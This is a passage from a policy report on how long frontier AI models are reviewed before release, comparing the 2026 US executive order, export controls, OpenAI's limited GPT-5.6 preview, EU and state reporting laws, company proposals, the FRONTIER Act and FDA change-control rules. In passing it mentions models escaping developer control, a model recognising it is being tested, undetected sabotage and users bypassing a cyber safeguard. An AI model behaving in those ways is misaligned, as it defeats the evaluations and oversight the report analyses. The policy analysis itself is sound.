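In its May review of Anthropic, METR objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic addressed this speed-up in its August report, which resolved some of the outstanding issues, but by then it had released Mythos Preview and Fable 5. METR did not publish its own assessment of the speed-up until November.

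Build time is difficult to define when a developer keeps updating the same model. Suppose a company trains a model for 180 days, then spends 30 days on an update that takes 60 days to check. The check takes twice as long as the update, but less than a third of the 210 days spent on training and the update combined. The company could publish whichever comparison looked better unless the supervisor specified when build time starts.

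Check time is just as easy to misread. A review can finish quickly because it was narrow or because it had more reviewers. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a long review can be inadequate and a short one excellent. Readers could interpret the figure better if it were published with the review's scope, the staff time used and a note of any information the developer withheld. Publishing check times could also push reviewers to hurry, as the FDA's goal dates may do.

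Review debt is a more useful idea than comparing the two clocks, but it has no natural unit. A count of open problems would give a badly worded survey question the same weight as a possible failure to detect sabotage. METR already labels its objections minor, significant or critical. A supervisor could publish a list of open problems with these labels, the age of each problem and the models released since someone first raised it. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon would have stayed on that list even after METR finished its evaluation, because METR never obtained a figure it trusted.

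## Which waiting periods have been tried for frontier AI?

CAISI's testing agreements set no minimum time for examining a model. In May 2026, the White House drafted an executive order that would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. The order that President Trump signed in June cut this to 30 days.

### From 90 days to 30

Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the May draft. Under it, developers of the most capable models could choose to give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". These partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, would get a model early to strengthen their defences before attackers had it.

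Industry officials pushed for a much shorter period of 14 days, according to the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but called it off hours beforehand, saying that it might get in the way of America's lead over China. SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026) cites a Politico report that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it. Sacks, a former White House adviser, also warned that a voluntary review might one day become compulsory. More than 60 conservative leaders, including Steve Bannon, had asked Trump to sign and wanted more oversight.

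Trump signed a revised version in private on 2 June, as Executive Order 14409. BGR found only two notable changes from the draft. The window was shorter, and the Secretary of Commerce had been added to the list of officials to consult. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the result a minor win for the industry, because most of what companies disliked in the draft remained.

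### What "up to 30 days" means

Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out advanced cyber operations. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and then work with officials to choose the trusted partners. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to work out the details.

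The 30 days are a maximum. A developer could offer three days and still comply with the wording, whereas the FDA can use all ten months of a standard review if it needs them. Press reports were sometimes unclear about this. SiliconANGLE, for example, described the May draft as asking for at least 90 days.

The window also closes when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer plans to give partners a model on 1 October and launch it publicly on 15 October, it could give the government access on 1 September, 44 days before the launch. But the order sets no length for the period between partner access and public launch, so the developer could cut it to a day.

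The order leaves out most of the other features that shape a review deadline. It has no test of whether a submission is complete, no clock-stop while a developer answers questions, and no fee to fund the review, which depends on existing budgets. It also has no rule for a review that is unfinished on day 30, and because the scheme is voluntary, the developer can go ahead with the release.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers stay out, if the NSA defines covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. A short review is a less serious problem here than it would be for a full safety case, because the scheme focuses on hacking and testers can skip the slow trials with human participants. But a model could fall below the threshold for hacking and still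 help someone make a biological weapon.

### What the order disclaims

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The May draft had the same sentence. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) takes it to mean that agencies may not impose such requirements.

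The wording only limits what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. In any case, the White House could not have created a general licensing scheme by order alone. Just Security argues that it would have needed a statute, existing or new, and that the courts would quickly have blocked a scheme without one.

The order also does not address developers who decline to take part. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) points out that this omission leaves agencies room to create incentives, and that voluntary standards may later become conditions for government contracts.

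### Export controls on Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. Axios' *Scoop* on GPT-5.6 says that the controls barred foreigners from using the models, which in effect forced Anthropic to take them off the market. A company that sells access over the internet would probably struggle to check every user's nationality. Anthropic later restored access.

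The department acted after the release and announced no fixed length, so the episode was not a waiting period. It is closer to American competition authorities' power to challenge a merger after its waiting period has ended, except that those authorities must persuade a court. The department also acted before agencies had finished designing the tests that the order called for. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, blamed a lack of preparation and expert staff for what he called an "almost vibes-based system".

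### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its release. A source said the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it.

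OpenAI complied, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to a few partners whose names it had shared with the government. It was publicly reluctant, and RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes its view that such a process should not become the "long-term default". CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced a general release, which followed on 9 July.

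The limited preview lasted 13 days, close to the 14 that industry representatives had asked for in May. But those 14 days would have come before trusted partners got the model, while OpenAI's 13 days came afterwards. Officials had seen a preview of the model's abilities before 26 June, so they had more than 13 days in all, though how many more is not public.

Having the developer's experts on hand must have saved time. It is harder to judge whether the tests were thorough, since neither the reports of the decision nor the White House's statement included any test results.

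The case also shows that the default rule in practice can differ widely from the written one. Under the order, a developer can release a model when the window closes. OpenAI had no closing date to rely on and held back the wider release until the administration was satisfied, as a drug company waits under deemed refusal.

### The unpublished August framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August, an official told CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 4 August it went over the document at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, but did not publish the text. Outsiders know about the framework only from people who attended such meetings or heard about them.

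Axios' *Scoop* reports that the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define either condition. Officials encouraged companies to submit a version as close as possible to the one they would release. Several parts of the administration share the review, which lasts up to 30 days. During that time, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models".

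Axios does not specify whose employees it means, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes the phrase to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework covers internal use, which most release reviews miss. The restriction would also burden developers. With 75 days between leading models, a 30-day restriction would stop much of the developer's staff from using each new model for 40 per cent of that time. Developers would have a strong reason to press for shorter reviews, or to submit a model only after their own researchers had finished with it.

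Asking for near-final versions lets officials test the model that people will actually use, but if they find a serious fault, the developer has little time to repair it before the planned release. Testing earlier snapshots would give more warning, but the reported framework seems to favour a single review.

The exclusion of open models, which anyone can download, is the hardest choice to defend on safety grounds. Nobody can recall copies of an open model, so a waiting period matters most for the models the framework excludes. The exclusion does spare smaller companies and academic researchers a review they might not be able to afford. Chinese developers, who make many of the strongest open models, would be unlikely to submit them for US government review anyway. Even so, Nolan reports that some open-model companies fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

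In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). CBS News reported that it was still secret the next day, and it remained so in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026). Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers and who may see it.

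### The September accord

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each agreed to four layers of checks:

- controls on a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
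- an internal team to test whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them independently
- a committee of independent board members to oversee the other three

The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding" and its text mentions that governments might later turn its measures into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

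The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and companies will aim to hold a first board review by then.

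None of these dates is a review deadline. A company can meet the December date by signing a contract with an auditor, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The audit also covers the company's controls in general, so the company can release new models during the audit. A good audit might still find faults that a 30-day test of one model would miss, such as a monitoring system whose output nobody reads.

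### Voluntary testing or licensing in practice?

Critics of different political leanings argue that the government now effectively licenses frontier models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's steps together created a licence, though no single one did. It says the controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had called the order an involuntary approval scheme when Trump signed it, and cited the events of June as proof. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Fortune that the secret process looked more arbitrary than the Biden administration's rules.

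After Axios reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official pointed to the disclaimer in the June order and described all testing and meetings as voluntary.

The official is right that the order gives nobody the power to refuse a release, but the critics have the better account of June and July. The Commerce Department had just shown that it could take a model off the market, which made the government's request hard to refuse, and OpenAI then accepted a restriction it openly disliked.

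Two cases in one month do not establish a lasting system, though, and later releases are hard to interpret. GPT-6.1 Sol came out 26 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a full 30-day review of Sol would have had to begin before Astra's release. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials reviewed the two models side by side, finished early, or left the cheaper one out.

OpenAI and Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no set date for a decision, so in that respect they had less protection than under a licensing system. Drug companies, by comparison, know what the FDA requires and when it aims to decide. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

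### Reporting without a review clock

European and state laws mostly set deadlines for developers to report, but no period for anyone to review the reports. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to a pre-release review. A developer that signs the safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the market. The report describes the model, the risks the developer assessed, and why it considers them acceptable.

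The full report can arrive up to 15 business days (about 21 calendar days) late if the developer immediately sends a shorter interim version and the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith. During OpenAI's busiest period, when its releases were 25 days apart on average, the full report on one model could have arrived four days before the next model.

The developer does not have to wait for an answer from the AI Office, which has no deadline for giving one. After release, however, the European Commission can use its powers under the AI Act to demand information, test the model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The waiting period is in effect zero days, which works well for a closed model with a fault that testers can find quickly.

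California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, follows a similar pattern. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it releases the model, and large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months. No official has to approve any of this. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI policy elsewhere.

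The other deadlines start when something goes wrong. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU code's limits range from two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to people's health.

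Short reporting deadlines like these help only if the developer recognises the incident. Even if a 72-hour rule had covered OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, the company might have reported nothing for two months, because its engineers did not at first understand what they had seen.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. With leading models about 75 days apart, a developer would release four or five between audits. The audits can show whether a developer follows its own safety rules, but they will usually come too late to affect a particular launch.

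### Waits that companies set themselves

Companies have also held back models when no law required it. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview worked like the trusted-partner stage of the June order, but Anthropic alone decided when to end it.

In November Amodei announced further waits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

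The 14-day wait covers a danger that a pre-release window can miss, because a developer may use a new model to help build its successor before releasing either. Two weeks gives the company's staff time to notice an obvious problem first. It is too short for a full outside review, but outsiders could run a few targeted tests.

A company can also shorten or drop a wait it chose for itself, particularly if a rival is about to overtake it. The pause on releases is stricter in one way, because it ends when the filters improve rather than on a set date. This avoids the pressure of a deadline, but Anthropic decides whether the filters are good enough.

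### The waiting periods compared

The table covers the main arrangements up to early December 2026. In most of them, the developer can release the model or keep selling it even if no outsider has finished checking it. The exceptions are the two US interventions in June, neither of which had a published time limit.

| Arrangement | What triggers it | Length | What may happen meanwhile | What follows expiry |
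|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 draft order (never signed) | Planned release to trusted partners | Up to 90 days | The government tests the model | No rule; the developer could release it |
| Executive Order 14409 | Planned release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days | The government tests the model | No rule; the developer can release it |
| August framework, as reported | A developer submits a near-final closed model | Up to 30 days | Officials test it; staff have limited access | Not public |
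| Export controls on Anthropic | Commerce Department directive | No announced length | Anthropic withdraws the models | No announced expiry; Anthropic later restored access |
| GPT-5.6 preview | White House request | 13 days, not fixed in advance | Approved partners use it; CAISI tests it | General release once officials lift the restriction |
| September accord | Company signs | Auditor hired by 31 December; no date for finishing | The company can release models | No stated consequence |
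| EU Code of Practice | Model goes on the EU market | Report due by then; full version up to 15 business days later | The model can be on sale | The Commission can investigate or order changes |
| California's SB 53 | Release, or a critical safety incident | Report due by release; 15 days for an incident, 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The model can stay in use | Possible fine for a missing report |
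| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The model can stay in use | Possible fine for a missing report |
| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Each year | Yearly audit | The developer can release models | The next yearly audit |
| Anthropic's research wait | A new frontier model | 14 days | No use of the model for capabilities research | That research can begin |

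## Should a model be released if its review is late?

Few of the arrangements tried so far have a rule for a late review, but a law that made review compulsory would need one. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals for such a law eight days apart, and the two proposals treat an unfinished review very differently.

### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes requiring a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and what risk remains. It could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response to them.

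CAISI would have to finish within a "defined statutory timeline", but the blueprint doesn't specify how many days. If CAISI ran late because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could "deploy without penalty". This is closer to a waiting period than to deemed approval, since CAISI would never approve models. The developer could release the model even if CAISI delivered a damning report on time. If the report were late, the developer could also release the model before the public had seen any findings.

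The phrase "other constraints" is broad enough to include waiting for the developer's own answers. Unless the law paused the deadline during those waits, a developer could gain by replying slowly. But a developer that launched without an evaluation might lose government customers, because OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation.

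### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic's (2026) framework would give the government power to stop a release. It focuses on biological weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Large developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would review it. A government agency could fine a developer that broke the rules or bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could make the developer restrict models already in use. Anthropic offers these powers as options for legislators to combine.

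Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should have releases "blocked or reversed" when models fail to meet high safety standards. He compares the idea to aircraft safety.

Anthropic's framework sets no deadline for the evaluator. It treats any case in which the evaluator "did not have sufficient time and/or access" for a proper evaluation as a violation. So a shortage of time would count against the developer, whereas under OpenAI's plan it would allow the developer to go ahead. Anthropic's rule would discourage companies from handing over a model a few days before launch. But it does not distinguish between a developer that left too little time and an evaluator that had too few staff, so a careful developer could break it through no fault of its own.

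The government could block a new model, but releases would not automatically wait for a review. The evaluator reviews a report every six months, and a developer that releases a leading model every 75 days would release two or three in that time. The government's power would have a time limit only if legislators chose to make the agency go to court. The agency could then act immediately against an imminent catastrophe, but its measures would lapse after "a set period" unless a court upheld them. Anthropic does not suggest how long that period should be.

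### Approval before release

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes full licensing, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of new aircraft. A developer would need permission to train any model above a set threshold of computing power. During training, it would agree with the regulator on a list of safety requirements and a test for each one. If the model met every requirement, the regulator would specify the permitted uses, and any other use would be illegal. A late review would therefore keep the model off the market.

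To save time, the developer would submit each result as soon as it was ready. The regulator would still need a final period to consider the evidence as a whole. *Certified Safe* calls the resulting delay a "deep challenge", because no developer's lead lasts longer than a year. It says the process may be hard to shorten enough without making it unreliable.

Companies have more reason to cooperate with a regulator when they can't sell without its approval. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the need for approval gives drug companies a strong motive to obey the law, while rich technology firms often treat fines as a routine expense. Carpenter and Ezell add that even a profitable drug company wants a good reputation with the regulator, because much of its future profit depends on products the regulator has yet to approve. Frontier developers would seek approval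 every few months, so they should feel this pressure even more.

R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023) argues against licensing because companies update AI systems weekly or even daily, so many audits would be obsolete before they were finished. It also argues that each formal sign-off would give opponents of AI another chance to slow it down, and that developers might move abroad. Leading companies that helped write the rules could use them to raise their rivals' costs. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's plan would bring accusations of this kind.

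R Street's point about obsolete audits is a good reason not to review every update, but it is a weaker argument against a 30-day review of leading models that come out 75 days apart. If the law covered every model sold in the United States, moving abroad would not help a developer that still wanted American customers. The risk that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves is harder to dismiss, given how much influence drug companies have over the FDA's review goals.

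R Street prefers to rely on existing agencies, some of which can already recall unsafe products. That approach works well for faults that appear gradually and that a company can correct, but it offers less protection against a model that does great damage in its first week.

### A deadline for the government

The FRONTIER Act would put a time limit on the government's restriction of a model instead of on its review. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the bill on 23 July 2026 with support from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Developers could release models without waiting for permission. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", but the restriction would expire unless the Secretary justified it again.

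The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control. A risk is "imminent" if it is present or impending.

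The Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued, unless the danger was too urgent.

- The developer has until 11 March, ten days later, to ask for a hearing.
- If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
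- The provisional order lapses on 15 April, after 45 days. An earlier decision on the hearing can end it sooner, because the order also lapses seven days after that decision.
- To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force, with a written finding that the risk exists.
- A final order issued on 14 April lapses on 13 July, after 90 days.

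The restriction would last 134 days in this example, long enough for a developer to have its next leading model ready. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that point. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals, but it forbids a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed. This would stop an official from restarting the 45 days indefinitely.

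The bill makes the government do more work the longer it wants a restriction to last. A developer could also apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. Courts could not normally review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a mistaken order could still block a developer's sales for up to 45 days.

An unfinished review would not be enough to justify an emergency order. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months and alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. But developers could release a new model before the verifier had examined it, so the emergency power depends on someone finding the danger quickly.

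The FRONTIER Act had not reached a committee vote by late August. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face incident.

### Too few reviewers

If developers can release a model when the review deadline passes, the review protects the public only when the evaluator can keep up. Khan (2026) raises this objection in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary with the same title as OpenAI's blueprint. OpenAI's requirement would have real force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release.

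CAISI's 2026 budget would cover about 15 full reviews a year at the pace of METR's review of automated research, if CAISI's staff did nothing else. If developers submitted 24 models in a year, nine would be released without review under OpenAI's rule. Those nine would wait under *Certified Safe*, leaving a backlog of about seven months' work by the end of the first year.

Neither rule supplies the missing staff. But developers that lose sales while they wait for a review have a reason to lobby for a larger evaluator or help pay for one, as drug companies did in 1992. If they can release without one, they have little reason to care whether Congress underfunds the evaluator.

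OpenAI's blueprint partly addresses the objection by delaying the requirement until CAISI is ready. But OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this first, the state rules would disappear before the federal system worked. That is a good reason to start the federal reviews before overriding state laws.

### A veto by delay

If a model cannot be released until an agency responds, the agency can block it by doing nothing. The agency might be short of staff, or officials might want to punish a company or favour its rival. Both are plausible, given that CAISI lost two directors within months in 2026.

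The dispute over Anthropic's models in June shows why a clear standard matters. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* reports that the government believed users could bypass a safeguard meant to stop the public model, Fable, from helping with cyber-attacks. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It still supported a power to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

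Anthropic suggests several protections in its framework. The agency could act only on listed violations, would have to treat models with equivalent abilities alike, and would face quick judicial review. However, the limit to listed violations would prevent the agency from acting if it spotted a danger the evaluator had missed.

These protections also help less when an agency makes no decision than when it makes a bad one. A company can ask a court to make a slow agency decide, but the model might no longer be at the frontier by the time the case ends. Under the FRONTIER Act, the restriction would end if officials failed to act. The bill would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to restrict a model for a different reason, such as a lesser threat to national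 security.

### Rivals and recalls

When a review is late, the developer loses sales and may lose its lead. If a rival is six months behind, a 30-day overrun uses up about a sixth of that lead. But a delay to public release need not delay research, because the developer can usually keep using the model and training its successor, unless the rule also restricts internal use. *Certified Safe* adds that approval before training could require better security, and a rival that stole a model would catch up much faster than one that benefited from a slow review.

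Withholding a model also hurts customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a warning that blunt restrictions can "hurt defenders, slow patching" and push people towards less transparent workarounds. This argument is strongest for cybersecurity, where the same model can help both attackers and defenders.

The case for waiting is much stronger when the developer plans to publish a model's weights, since nobody can recall the copies. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could only stop the developer from distributing more copies. The bill treats a weight release as a significant change that requires a new public report, but the developer can publish that report at the moment of release, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

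Closed models can also do irreversible damage. If one helps someone design a weapon, switching it off does not take back the design. But switching it off does prevent further misuse, so releasing a closed model late in an unfinished review is less risky.

### Middle courses

If a review misses its deadline, a law could allow a limited release rather than a full launch or none. OpenAI's 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 worked roughly this way. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary restrict a model for only certain users, purposes or means of access.

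We can use the earlier model of harm from errors to estimate roughly what a limited release might achieve. Of 20 late reviews, one concerns an unsafe AI model and 19 concern safe ones. We assume that a limited release prevents 80 per cent of the harm from the unsafe model and halves the harm from delaying the others. All the figures are illustrative.

| Harm from an unsafe model | Cost of delaying a safe one | Full release | No release | Limited release |
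|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 100 | 38 | 39 |
| 20 | 2 | 20 | 38 | 23 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 190 | 115 |

Limited release never has the lowest cost here, but it is always close, which makes it attractive when nobody yet knows how dangerous the model is. The result depends on choosing users well. If the limits prevented only 40 per cent of the harm, the cost in the first row would rise from 39 to 79. Officials who choose the users could also favour certain companies, and a few trusted customers may never try the attacks that criminals would. Limited release does not work for models whose weights are published.

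A single extension would help when a review is nearly finished. The evaluator would have to name the unanswered question and explain how more time would settle it, so a general shortage of staff would not qualify. A 30-day review extended by 15 days would still fit well within the 75 days between leading models. However, evaluators might come to treat day 45 as the real deadline, as FDA reviewers seem to do with extended goal dates.

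The default could also depend on how much damage a mistake might do. *Certified Safe* suggests closer scrutiny for models trained with more computing power and lighter rules for less risky ones. By the same logic, a developer could release a closed model similar to one that had already passed review if the review deadline passed, but would have to wait for the review to finish before publishing the weights of a much more capable model.

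Sorting models this way requires some idea of how dangerous each one is before its review is complete. The evaluator could run a short set of tests in the first week and announce which default applies, giving the developer about three weeks to prepare. These tests will miss some dangers, particularly if the model recognises that it is being tested. For closed models with unclear results, the most sensible default is limited release, with a fixed date for wider access unless the evaluator gives specific reasons against it.

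## Which model updates should need a new review?

A lighter rule for models similar to one that has passed review only works if somebody decides what counts as similar. Drug regulators do this through change control, which sorts changes to an approved product by the review they need. The FDA handles thousands of manufacturing changes a year, too many to review each like a new drug.

### Changing an approved drug

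American companies must tell the FDA about every change to the conditions of a drug's approval, and the timing depends on how likely the change is to make the drug less safe or effective. The FDA (2004) wrote the current tiers for these changes into its rules to carry out a 1997 law. The EU calls such changes variations and sorts them into three main types. The table draws on the US federal regulation, eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*; the European Commission's *Guidelines on the details of the various categories of variation* (2025), which took effect in January 2026; and the EMA's *New variations guidelines to streamline lifecycle management of medicines* (2025).

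| Category | Example | When the company can make the change |
|---|---|---|
| US, prior approval | A new sterilisation method | After the FDA approves it; the goal is four months |
| US, 30-day notice | Equipment of a different design for making a protein drug, with the process unchanged | 30 days after the FDA receives the notice, unless it objects |
| US, immediate notice | A stronger warning on the label | As soon as the FDA receives the notice |
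| US, annual report | An editorial correction to the label | At once; the company reports it within the year |
| EU, Type IA | A change of company address | At once; the company notifies the regulator within 12 months, or immediately for some changes |
| EU, Type IB | A safety update already agreed with the regulator | 30 days after the procedure starts, unless the regulator objects |
| EU, Type II | A new medical use | After approval, usually 60 to 90 active days |

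Under EU medicines rules, whether a change needs an explicit decision depends on its size. *Notification procedure for minor variations of type IB* (2020), an article of the EU's variations regulation, treats the EMA's opinion as favourable if the company hears no objection within 30 days. A larger change, called a Type II variation, has to wait for a decision, and the review period pauses while the company answers questions.

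The American 30-day notice is closer to a waiting period. The company can start selling the changed drug on day 30, but the FDA keeps reviewing the change and can order the company to stop. The FDA aims to finish these reviews in six months, so a changed drug could be on sale for about five months before the agency decides.

In both systems the company chooses the category and the regulator can overrule it. The FDA has 30 days to reply that a change needs prior approval. European regulators check a Type IB notice within seven days and can move it up to Type II if the change might significantly affect the medicine. A company that isn't sure how to classify a change normally files it as Type IB, so an unfamiliar change gets at least a short review.

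Some changes are too large for change control. In the United States, a company whose drug application relies partly on studies of other products must file a new application, not a supplement, to switch to a different active ingredient.

Companies can also agree on tests with the FDA in advance. If the agency approves a protocol for testing a certain kind of manufacturing change, including the results the company must get, later changes of that kind may move to a lower tier.

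### Planned changes to AI-enabled devices

The FDA has extended this idea to medical devices that use AI, such as software that reads scans. Their makers often want to retrain the software on new data, and each significant change would normally need a new submission. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

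The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often the maker expects to make it, and whether software or a person will carry it out.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. It also sets the results each update must achieve.
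- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures on X-rays and wants to retrain it every year. Its plan might require each new version to find at least as many fractures as the authorised one, with no more false alarms. The test images should generally come from hospitals that did not supply the training images, so the software can't pass by relying on patterns specific to one hospital's images. The company can release a new version that passes and update the label, but otherwise it has to keep the old version or make a new submission.

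The plan could also cover X-rays from a new make of scanner, but not software that looks for tumours, because every change must stay within the device's intended use. The FDA wants the plan to contain a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. Changing the plan generally requires another submission, and a company that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally.

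The FDA says interest in these plans has been strong since it proposed them in 2019. By the end of 2024, it had reviewed submissions containing them, mostly for devices that use machine learning. The August 2025 version of its guidance covers all three main routes to market. None of this shows how often makers use their plans after approval or whether the updated devices work as well as the FDA expected.

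A frontier developer could write a similar plan for routine updates, but a general-purpose model has no narrow intended use to limit the changes. Fractures are also easier to count than the ways a person might misuse a chatbot. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not systematically list possible misuses of their AI systems. The plan would also depend on the quality of its tests, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed every test that OpenAI required.

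### What AI laws count as a modified model

California's SB 53 requires a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, finds that New York's and Illinois's laws have largely similar reporting rules. Under SB 53, a large developer decides for itself whether a modification is substantial, but it must publicly describe how it makes that decision.

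The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a federal discussion draft from June (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are releasing the weights, adding a feature and letting customers fine-tune the model.

This definition is circular, because a developer has to know whether a change calls for a risk assessment before it can tell whether the change is substantial. It also fits some changes badly, such as retraining, which can alter a model's behaviour without changing its deployment. Elsewhere the draft treats fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as substantial modifications, so the definition was probably meant to include them.

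The draft would let the Commerce Department write clearer criteria. It would also allow the director of CAISI to order an extra audit after a substantial modification.

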